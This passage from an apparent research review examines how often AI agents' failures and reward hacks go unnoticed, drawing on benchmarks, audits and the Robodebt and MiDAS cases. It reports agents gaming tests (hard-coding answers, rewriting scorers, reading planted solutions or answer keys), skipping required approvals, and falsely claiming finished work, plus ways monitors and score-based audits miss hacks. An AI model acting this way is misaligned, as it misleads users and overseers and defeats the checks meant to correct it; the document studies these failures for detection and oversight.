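That is about one run in six, so a weak agent can fail without a crash or a failed test. The true share may be higher, since nobody read the code that passed the scanner and scoring rule. The measured share may also be unrepresentative, because the researchers chose many of the tasks to follow up on kinds of flaws they had already seen. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether a stronger one would have made fewer such mistakes or less obvious ones.

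In 48% of the confirmed cases the agent left out a protection that the task called for, and in 31% it introduced a new flaw. In the remaining 21% it added a protection that an attacker could get around. For instance, one agent tried to stop users from opening files outside a permitted folder but compared the file paths as plain text, which isn't reliable. These partial defences had the highest average score for how easily someone could exploit them, although this is a rough score based on matching patterns in the code.

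A partial defence may be the hardest of the three for a reviewer to notice, because the code appears to deal with the problem. Writing one also takes more knowledge than leaving the hole open, since the agent has to recognise the danger. Moderate skill could therefore make a failure less visible than complete ignorance would, but nobody has tested this by giving reviewers both kinds of code.

Several of the agent programs used separate copies of the model to plan the work, write the code and review it. The reviewers rarely caught the flaw. In one case the planner didn't mention that file paths needed restricting, the programmer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking that it was complete. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven programs produced code with the same type of flaw, and these cases make up 63% of the total. Every program used the same model and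 similar instructions, so either could explain why the programs shared flaws.

### Business tasks that look finished

When an agent handles hotel bookings or insurance claims, a program can check its work by comparing the final records with what they should contain. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used this method in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which tests agents in ThinkingBox, a system developed at Microsoft. They wrote 507 tasks in retail, hotels, car insurance and internal staff support, modelled on real cases but with invented records. The agent has to follow a company policy, question a customer or employee played by another language model, and look up or change records with the tools provided. Eighteen models attempted each task 20 times. A run passes only if the final records match the expected ones exactly, and in 30 of the tasks the agent's last message must also meet a requirement.

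Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and tells the guest it has added the request. But the relevant field is still empty, and the guest finds out on arrival.

The opposite mistake can be even harder to notice. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveller who wants to swap a suite for a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval for the swap, but Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download, skipped this step on 15 of its 20 attempts. It switched the room, issued a refund, closed the support ticket and reported that the change was complete. The traveller got what they wanted and wouldn't have reason to complain, so the company would probably discover the missing approval only by checking its own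 records.

Li and colleagues calculated how many failures some less resource-intensive checks would have missed. They pooled 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 (66%) failed.

| Cheap check | Failures that passed it | *d* | Unnoticed failures per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent said it had finished and asked no question | 85% | 0.15 | 56 |
| It also used a tool that changes records | 81% | 0.19 | 53 |
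| Its last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67% | 0.33 | 44 |

Two-thirds of the failures passed the last check, even though it looks quite demanding. In 43% of all failures the agent made an unwanted change, and in 25% it left out a required one.

These figures combine weak and strong models, so they can't show whose failures were easier to notice. Li and colleagues come closer with a separate breakdown by model, which sorts each model's failed runs in a fixed order. They first removed every run in which the agent hit a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup and didn't recover. They then removed runs in which the agent never made a necessary change, followed by runs that ended with an incomplete or premature message. In the remaining runs, the agent changed the records incorrectly, but the log showed no unrecovered error and the reply seemed complete. These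 failures would be the hardest to spot by reading the log.

| Model | *f* | Share of failures with a wrong change and no other sign | Such failures per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.34 | 2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 8% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.42 | 2% | 1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.43 | 8% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 9% | 6 |
| o3-pro | 0.81 | 28% | 22 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.86 | 23% | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 23% | 21 |
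| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.95 | 14% | 14 |

The weakest models failed more often, and a larger share of their failures left no sign of trouble. For a checker who reads the whole log, *d* may therefore be higher for strong models than for weak ones on these tasks. This is some of the best evidence against the common assumption, because every model had the same tasks, tools and rules.

It is weaker than it looks, though. The sorting order puts a run with one unsuccessful lookup in the first group even if the lookup had nothing to do with the final mistake. Errors are also common in the logs of successful runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run and still passed two-thirds of its runs, so a checker would have to work out which errors the agent had recovered from. Checking the last tool response would not settle this, because most failures involved an unrecovered problem somewhere, yet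 two-thirds of those in the pooled data ended without an error.

Some weaker models also had more failures that a customer would notice. About 14% of Qwen3.5-9B's failures and 15% of Mistral-Large-3's were in the group with incomplete or premature messages, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. So a weak model can have more of both obvious and invisible failures than a strong one.

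ThinkingBox can't measure whether customers notice failures. The simulated customer never sees the records, and it is instructed to thank the agent whenever the last message seems to settle the matter. On 477 of the tasks, the strict check also doesn't cover what the agent said. An agent that made the right change and then described it wrongly would pass, so the results probably leave out some silent failures.

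### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

If an agent gives a different wrong answer each time, someone who runs it twice may realise that something is wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer each time, a second run looks like confirmation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind, using a standard result from statistics:

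error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its average squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias but a variance of 9, so its average squared error is also 9. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has an average answer of 13, a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

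Hägele and colleagues tested leading models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions, software bugs and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less consistent its errors were. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were no more consistent and sometimes less so. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They can measure consistency only on tasks with a definite right answer, so the result may not carry over to open-ended work.

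ThinkingBox's repeated runs also show no simple relationship between a model's capability and how consistently it fails the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 failed about equally often, but tasks that Claude Opus 5 failed on all 20 attempts account for about 62% of its failures, against 26% for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 also had similar failure rates, but their shares were 70% and 14%. The weakest model in the table above, Mistral-Large-3, reached 78%, but a model that fails 95% of the time would reach about 40% by chance alone.

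These differences affect how useful rerunning a task is. If an agent gets a task wrong on a share *p* of its runs, a second run after a wrong first one will be right with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is one half, one extra run has a 50% chance of producing a right answer to compare with the wrong one, and four extra runs have a 94% chance of producing at least one. When *p* is 1, every extra run will also be wrong, and they may all be wrong in the same way. Rerunning could therefore expose many of Kimi-K3's failures but far fewer of GPT-6 Astra's.

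Comparing runs is also difficult in practice. Two correct pieces of work may look different, so the user has to compare what they do. And an agent that has already issued a refund can't safely repeat the task unless someone has set up a copy of the records.

Mehta's results seem to conflict with the finding that long tasks produce erratic errors. For almost every bug, a model either fixed it on all five runs or failed on all five. Mehta describes the wrong patches as nearly identical, but the measurements suggest that their wording differed considerably while the idea mostly stayed the same. On a scale where identical patches score 1, the text of a model's wrong patches for the same bug scored between 0.18 and 0.39 on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for unrelated patches. On a measure of similar meaning, they scored 0.80 to 0.91, compared with about 0.5 for unrelated patches.

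The wrong patches also weren't unusually similar. Mehta's average similarity over all bugs, apparently on the same text scale, ranges from 0.13 to 0.42, about as high as for the silent failures. A user therefore can't treat similar patches as either a warning or reassurance.

Run length may explain part of the apparent conflict. Mehta found that silent failures were more common where a model's runs were short, though the correlation was weak (−0.26). This fits the finding of Hägele and colleagues that errors become more erratic as runs get longer. On the bug about unwanted data conversion, GPT-5 reached the wrong answer in seven steps on average, but Claude made the same mistake every time despite taking 30 to 50 steps.

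Training can reduce a model's failures while increasing the share that come from tasks it never passes. When Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks, rewarding it only when the final records were right, its failure rate on the 507 tasks fell from 48% to 39%. The number of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, but the number it never passed also rose, from 54 to 61. The tasks it never passed went from 22% of its failures to about 31%, so a second run would have helped with a smaller share of failures. In the hotel example, the trained model no longer made the unauthorised change. A reward based on whether the agent said it had finished would presumably not have achieved that.

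In one respect, consistent errors are easier to find, because they recur. Suppose an agent misreads a refund policy and each affected customer has a 2% chance of noticing. After 100 cases, the chance that at least one customer has noticed is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. The company can then search for every case of the same kind and correct them together. If the agent had made 100 unrelated mistakes, finding one would do little to help find the rest. Recurrence helps only if somebody has a chance of noticing. If every customer gains from the mistake, as the traveller with the cheaper room did, it can recur thousands of times without a complaint.

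A consistent error is also easier to trace to its cause. An investigator can rerun the agent, changing one instruction or record at a time, and see when the error disappears. An erratic error may not recur on a rerun, and if it disappears after a change, that could be luck. For example, an agent that fails on half its runs will succeed five times in a row by chance about 3% of the time, so the investigator needs at least five runs after each change to be fairly confident that the change made the difference.

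## Reward hacking and the audits that uncovered it

An agent is reward hacking when it scores well on a task without achieving the task's purpose. As the SpecBench results showed, a poor score on held-out tests doesn't prove that an agent hacked. To count hacks, researchers have to look at what the agent did, such as which files it opened and whether it changed the program that scored it.

If weak agents hack more often than strong ones, they produce more failures to notice. People may also find their hacks sooner if the hacks are clumsier. Researchers have plenty of data on how often agents hack, with mixed results, but much less on how soon people find the hacks.

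### How often weak and strong agents hack

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested coding agents on 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent worked in a folder that held the visible tests and the script that ran them, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or alter the script. To find hacks, the researchers held some tests back, checked for edits to the test files and had language models judge the finished programs. They then read the flagged cases themselves.

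Gabor and colleagues also compared ten models in the same simple agent program. Models that solved more of the problems mostly hacked less, and this pattern was clearest among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that a fixed set of problems can't establish whether more capable models hack less, since a model that can solve those problems may still hack on harder ones.

Nine of the problems were faulty because their tests rejected some correct answers. In a separate comparison of three commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, solved more of the other 145 problems than either of the other agents and hard-coded the expected answers on only one. On the nine faulty problems, it hard-coded the answers on four, again more than either of the others. Nine problems are a very small sample, but on some of them an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding the answers.

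In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer jobs, such as cleaning data or searching server logs. Each job had an honest solution, but the agent could also find shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers. One program checked whether the answer was right, and another separately applied fixed rules to the full log of commands and files to identify exploits. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table shows six of the models.

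| Model | Success | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but one never used an exploit on the standard tasks and the other used one on more than a tenth of them. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate is only about 0.26. Even that may be too high, because correct answers count as successes even when they are copied, which raises the success rates of models that use exploits.

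A model's training seems to affect reward hacking more than its skill does. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero and V3 the same design and initial training, then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples. R1-Zero exploited the tasks more than 20 times as often as V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

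All 13 models hacked the harder versions of the tasks more often than the standard ones, although the available shortcuts were the same. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on a harder version and 12 on a standard one. Hacking rates also jumped at the fifth step of the longer jobs, the first step whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. A weak agent may therefore have more reason to hack on a fixed set of tasks, because it finds more of them hard.

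### Why the answer depends on the test

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, gave agents an opportunity to hack by adding a folder with the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. Software logged every time an agent opened those files, so nobody had to judge whether it had hacked. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them on 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 on 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 47.7%. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't expressly forbid reading them, so some agents may have treated reading them as acceptable. When the instructions warned agents to avoid unintended solutions, the rate fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose to 59.8% for Gemini.

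Roth and colleagues then ran GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on two other benchmarks. On coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a cheat can pass, all four models hacked between 78% and 100% of the time. On EvilGenie, they hacked at most 2% of the time. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four when it could open the planted folder, and the least on the impossible tasks.

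Whether a weak or a strong agent hacks more often can depend on the tasks. In a simple model, an agent's hack rate is *s* × *k*, where *s* is the share of tasks on which it gets stuck and looks for another way to pass, and *k* is the chance that it then finds and uses one. Better agents get stuck less often, which lowers *s*, but they are also better at finding loopholes, which can raise *k*. Suppose that, on a set of solvable tasks, a weak agent gets stuck on 50% and hacks 10% of those, while a strong agent gets stuck on 5% and hacks 60% of those. The weak agent then hacks 5% of all the tasks and the strong one 3%. If the tasks are impossible, both agents always get stuck, so if *k* stays the same, the weak agent hacks 10% of them and the strong one 60%.

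| Test | Can an agent pass honestly? | What counts as a hack | Do stronger models hack less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | Yes, on nearly every problem | Copying expected answers or changing the tests | Mostly, and most clearly among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Yes | Any of six kinds of shortcut | No clear relationship |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | Yes | Opening the planted solution or tests | Unknown, since all five models were strong |
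| Impossible tasks | No | Passing | No, stronger models generally hacked more |

Even within one benchmark, the share of runs flagged can vary widely by task. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) examined 91 runs in which agents had to improve a small language model's score on one of six tests. Their detector flagged 10 of 14 runs on one test and none of 15 on another.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also concludes that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. The coding company Cursor found that they generally did, except among GPT models. More capable models also generally hacked more on the impossible tasks, except among Claude models. SpecBench recorded more hacking by weaker models, but its measure counts inability as hacking, which makes those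 models look worse. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

Rogero is more confident that hacks grow more sophisticated as models improve. Early systems found theirs by accident, such as the robot hand described earlier and a boat in a video game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The trend looks real, but it is partly due to newer agents having more opportunities to hack. The boat could only steer, while the newer agents could run any command and often had internet access.

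A sophisticated hack isn't always hidden, either. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, it found the answer already calculated in the scoring program's memory and returned that. It also stopped the scorer from measuring the time properly, and a comment in its code explained both steps. After Claude Opus 5 read a reference solution in one of Roth and colleagues' planted folders, it said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without using the solution.

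### How people found the hacks

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write programs for graphics chips and improve them over many rounds. The company reported that some of these programs ran up to 381 times faster than the standard versions, and it released about 30,000 programs as a "verified" collection. Within days, a Twitter user looked through some of them and found that the system was cheating. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that the system had discovered a flaw in how the evaluation software used memory, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers.

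Sakana AI confirmed the flaw in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company later published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with a new benchmark meant to close such loopholes. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a similar trick, in which a program does nothing and the evaluation software reads an answer left over in memory. Sakana's own checks had passed the flawed programs, but outsiders found the problem quickly because the company had made an extraordinary claim and published the programs behind it.

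METR was already looking for hacks when it published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. One of its test collections, RE-Bench, has AI research tasks with open-ended scores, so METR began with runs that had scored suspiciously well. After finding hacks in three groups of tasks, it read every o3 run in those groups and found far more, because many attempted hacks had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. The other collection, HCAST, has many pass-or-fail tasks and no score above 1, so METR couldn't look for suspiciously high scores. Instead, it had another model read the output and report anything suspicious, then reviewed the reports by hand.

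METR found hacks in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs. They were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where o3 could usually read the whole scoring program, and on one RE-Bench task o3 hacked on every run. These hacks weren't misunderstandings, since o3 answered no all ten times METR asked whether one hack it had planned fitted what the user wanted. On another task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of 20 attempts, and telling it not to cheat left that rate unchanged.

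The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, reviewed old records of agent runs that it had collected for other purposes. Successful reward hacks in these records had been counted as solved tasks. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in late 2025. Reward hacks accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, in which agents attack software with known flaws. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs and by gaming the tests in at least 0.2%.

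There were too many records for people to read, so CAISI gave each one to several language models, along with a list of known tricks, the original score and the intended solution (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). People then checked every successful hack that CAISI reported. Nobody checked all the runs that the models had not flagged, so the percentages are minimums.

In spring 2026, an audit of popular agent benchmarks found over 1,000 recorded runs in which the software around the model had supplied answers, but only 28 confirmed cases in which a model itself had cheated. The score alone doesn't show whether the model or the software was responsible. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* gives examples. An agent called Pilot came with the tests for every task. Its developer said this was an accident, and Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard.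 Another, ForgeCode, began each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several cases it downloaded the solution and put it in the file. Terminal-Bench rescored those runs. A third product, OB-1, had encrypted solutions stored inside the program, which a model is very unlikely to have put there.

Leaked answers also distort capability scores. A weak model that receives the solution can score as well as a strong one, so anyone comparing weak and strong agents may put it in the wrong group until someone finds the leak.

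Some hacks leave nothing wrong in the finished work. According to Rogero, in June 2026 Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A developer might be happy with such a patch, which may well be correct, but the score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new bug.

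### Whether weak agents' hacks come to light sooner

A clumsy hack may fail, and then even a simple check catches it. EvilGenie compared commercial agents, and the weakest, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, solved 42% of the 145 sound problems. On 33 of the 145, it either hard-coded answers or submitted a heuristic, a shortcut that works for some inputs but not in general. Of those 33 programs, 26 failed tests that the agent could see. The other 7 passed them, and 3 of those also passed the held-out tests. Codex produced only 2 such programs, 1 of which passed the visible tests.

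If the visible tests are the checker, the detection rate *d* for Claude Code's hacks and heuristics is 79%, which fits the common assumption fairly well. But the tests missed 7 of Claude Code's and only 1 of Codex's, because Claude Code used them much more often. Two programs are too few to give a useful detection rate for Codex.

A failed hack also tends to look like an honest failure, because the tests reject the program and nobody asks why it was wrong. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On Cybench, where agents must find a secret string, all 14 models tried guessing it on at least one task, and none ever guessed right. The scores correctly recorded these runs as failures but did not show that the agents had tried to cheat. Strong models also fail at cheating. Rogero reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 went looking for the answer key to a web-browsing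 test, it succeeded in 2 runs and failed in 16.

When hacks succeeded in CAISI's tests, stronger models sometimes used methods that weaker ones didn't. For example, only o3 and GPT-5 solved Cybench puzzles by finding the answers online. But some of the weaker models' hacks also worked. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw that would send a server into an endless loop, but it instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding.

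The owner of a real server would have noticed this crude attack almost at once, but the scoring program only checked whether the server had stopped responding, so it recorded a success. CAISI found the attack in the same search that uncovered o3 and GPT-5 looking things up online, so this case gives no reason to think that the weaker models' hacks had come to light any sooner.

Reading an agent's written reasoning helps detect some hacks. In Thaman's experiment, 72% of exploits by models that showed their reasoning came with an explicit justification, often one that treated the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%. Thaman doesn't say whether that share differed between weaker and stronger models.

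METR warns that developers who penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking may remove the obvious hacks and leave subtler ones, as in the earlier example of training against a checker.

### Searching where scores are high

Sakana's users and METR's staff both began by checking results that looked too good. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it could hide the hacks of weak agents. Suppose a hack adds 20 points to a score out of 100, and auditors read every run that scores above 85. A strong agent that would score between 60 and 80 without the hack scores between 80 and 100 with it, so the auditors read most of its hacked runs. The hack raises a weak agent's scores from between 20 and 40 to between 40 and 60, so the auditors read none of them. Even if both agents hack equally often, the auditors will conclude that only the strong one does.

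The bias doesn't always favour weak agents, because some hacks replace the score instead of adding to it. In one of METR's examples, o3 altered the scoring program so that it always gave full marks, which would work equally well for an agent that couldn't do the task. A perfect score from a weak agent ought to look more suspicious than one from a strong agent, provided the auditors compare each run with that agent's usual scores. Hacks that produce a modest, believable improvement are the most likely to go unnoticed.

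A hack that produced a modest speedup could easily have gone unnoticed in Sakana's results. The speedup of 381 times drew attention, but the median across all 250 tasks was 1.34, so a hack that made a program appear 1.34 times faster would have looked like a typical result. KernelBench's developers now recommend checking whether a claimed speedup is plausible, which should catch the extreme cases but not a hack that small.

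METR compared its search methods on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and weaker model than o3. It found three hacks by checking suspiciously high scores and four with an AI monitor. Two hacks were found both ways, making five in total, and two of the five were in runs without suspiciously high scores. This is the most direct evidence that the bias exists, though five hacks are very few and METR didn't report the same comparison for a stronger model.

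The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hacks both methods missed. If the methods work independently, the monitor should find about two-thirds of all hacks, as it did with the three high-scoring ones. Since it found four, there would be about six in total, and both methods would have missed one. But both probably work best on blatant hacks, in which case the true number is higher. METR says its counts may be a significant underestimate.

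Most benchmarks mark each task as passed or failed, so a successful hack looks like any other pass. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes an agent that was asked how long a route takes. It answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the WebArena benchmark marked this correct, though the right answer was 63 minutes. This may have been a mistake rather than a hack. Anyone who read the answer would have seen the problem, but people have no reason to read an answer when all they see is a pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found flaws in the set-up or scoring of many agent benchmarks.

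*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 4,487 passing runs in its collection, which came from five coding benchmarks. For each run, an AI auditor looked for a requirement that the program might have broken and wrote a test for it. The test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second AI reviewer agreed that the instructions required the behaviour. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing programs were wrong. One program had cut off part of a compressed file to make it smaller, which ruined the file, but it passed because the official test compared only the lengths.

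Many of these failures were oversights, and Yao and colleagues don't say how many were hacks. The total also depends on how strictly an auditor reads the instructions. A version of the method that saves work by reusing tests across programs rejected 1,863 programs on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections. Because all the programs came from leading models, the study can't show whether a larger or smaller share of a weak agent's passes would have been wrong.

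Detectors that ignore the score avoid this bias. Shi and colleagues' detector, which reads only the record of what the agent did, flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the benchmark's own auditors had ruled to be cheating, and about a dozen more. Some of the additional flags may be false alarms, but the auditors had checked only whether the agent trained on test questions or used a forbidden model. The detector also counts subtler tricks, such as repeating the same training with different random settings and keeping the best result. That would usually raise a score only a little, so a search for high scores would miss it.

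Thaman's rules also apply to every run, whatever its score, so the search for high scores can't explain the differences between those 13 models. The rules could still miss unfamiliar tricks. Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had passed and found no hacks, but 0 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of missed hacks of up to about 6%, which is higher than the exploit rate Thaman reported for most of the weaker models.

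The benchmarks by Thaman and by Gabor and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models, but they had built-in detectors, so they can't show how long a hack would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The audits examined hacks that had gone unnoticed, but few included weak models or compared when each hack happened with when someone found it. The UK government's AI institute included only leading models in its 2026 cheating tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried to cheat.

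A better audit would sample runs at random from weak and strong agents on the same tasks, whatever their scores, and record how long each hack had gone unnoticed. A small sample would be enough to check whether hacks are common among runs with ordinary scores. If 5% of a weak agent's ordinary-looking runs contain a hack, a careful reader of 60 randomly chosen ones has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

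## Audits of simple automated systems that did harm for years

A hacked benchmark mostly gives people a misleading score, but governments and hospitals have relied on faulty automation for decisions about people's money and medical care, sometimes for years. These systems were far simpler than today's agents. Some applied fixed rules, and others were classifiers, which score a case or sort it into a category. These cases can't show how often agents fail or how often people notice, but they do test whether a system's incompetence makes its failures easy to notice.

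### Robodebt

In July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a program, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefits depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income figures for whole years. The department divided the yearly figure evenly between fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income. According to Austaxpolicy, this method assumes steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. It works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

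Suppose a student earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the student's earnings over the whole year gives $750 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150, the department concludes that it overpaid the student by $300 in each of those 13 fortnights and demands $3,900, although the student owes nothing.

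A royal commission later investigated the scheme. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the answer was reliable. Under Robodebt, they defended averaging as a last resort for people who didn't supply their own figures. But about 60% of the 2,600 people in a pilot didn't respond, and in the scheme's last three financial years officials used averaging for 52% to 66% of debts.

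*Accountability and justice* reports a total of about $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people, or nearly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost $752 million.

The department had evidence of the fault before the scheme started. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. That figure includes small discrepancies, so it doesn't mean that 95% of people would have owed nothing, but it was a clear sign that the method didn't work. The Attorney-General's Department's summary also records a series of warnings from other people.

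| Date | Who raised the problem | What they said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law | Advised that averaged debts might not comply with the law |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Told managers that the process missed information needed to calculate a debt |
| December 2016 | Recipients and the press | Complained publicly, in growing numbers |
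| March 2017 | The Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Ruled that averaging didn't provide enough evidence of a debt |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a senior barrister | Criticised the scheme at a law conference while a department lawyer emailed colleagues a summary |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | Gave the opinion that led the government to stop |

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, more than four years after the program began.

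Recipients were in the best position to notice the mistake, since they knew when they had worked. By early 2017 so many were complaining that the department's complaints system was under strain. But each complaint concerned one debt, and officials could correct that debt without changing the method. One recipient, Ms Masterton, challenged a debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and the department recalculated it five days later. The government then tried to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful.

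The tribunal could overturn individual decisions and often did. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites at least 424 cases in which the tribunal faulted averaging, about one for every thousand people with a debt. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of appeals told the commission that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read them all. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing these decisions, and a Federal Court judgment that the government could have avoided the harm by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

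An appeal would also have made the rulings public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, so the rulings attracted little attention.

Bureaucratic neglect was only part of the problem. The commission found that officials concealed the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017, and told the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful. Robodebt was therefore not a silent failure. The detection rate *d* was high if we count the recipients as checkers, and close to zero if a failure counts as noticed only when someone with the power to stop the scheme accepts that it was wrong. The earlier argument that people withdraw a visibly bad agent depended on someone having both the authority and the wish to do so. No one had both in this case, because the people with the authority wanted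 the savings.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) falsely accused people of unemployment benefit fraud from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). For most of that time, nobody actively supervised the system. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a later state review found 93% of the fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong.

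That figure is a share of accusations, not of all the claims that MiDAS handled, so it isn't the failure rate *f*. But it shows that the problem would have been easy to find. If 93% of findings are wrong, the chance that three picked at random are all correct is 0.07<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.03%. An employee who checked a few findings could have discovered in an afternoon that something was badly wrong.

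Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that the Detroit Free Press obtained under a freedom of information law. The records point to a fault in how the $47 million system imported data as one cause of the errors. Because of this fault, the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

Another cause was averaging people's quarterly wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers roughly 28,000 further cases that the computer had identified but that also had some staff involvement. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged the wages.

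With a person involved, 47.5% of the findings were wrong, compared with 93% without one. Human involvement may have helped, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. If the staff relied on the same averaged wages as the computer, they would have repeated its mistake, much as an AI reviewer misses an agent's errors when it is prone to the same ones.

The accused often knew that they hadn't committed fraud, but some didn't find out about the accusation in time. State auditors found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal by the deadline. Others did appeal, and in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), an advocate describes travelling to hearings with claimants who had taken time off work and learning on arrival that the case had been dismissed. Each dismissal removed one false accusation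 without exposing the pattern. The backlog of appeals of all kinds passed 26,000 in April 2015.

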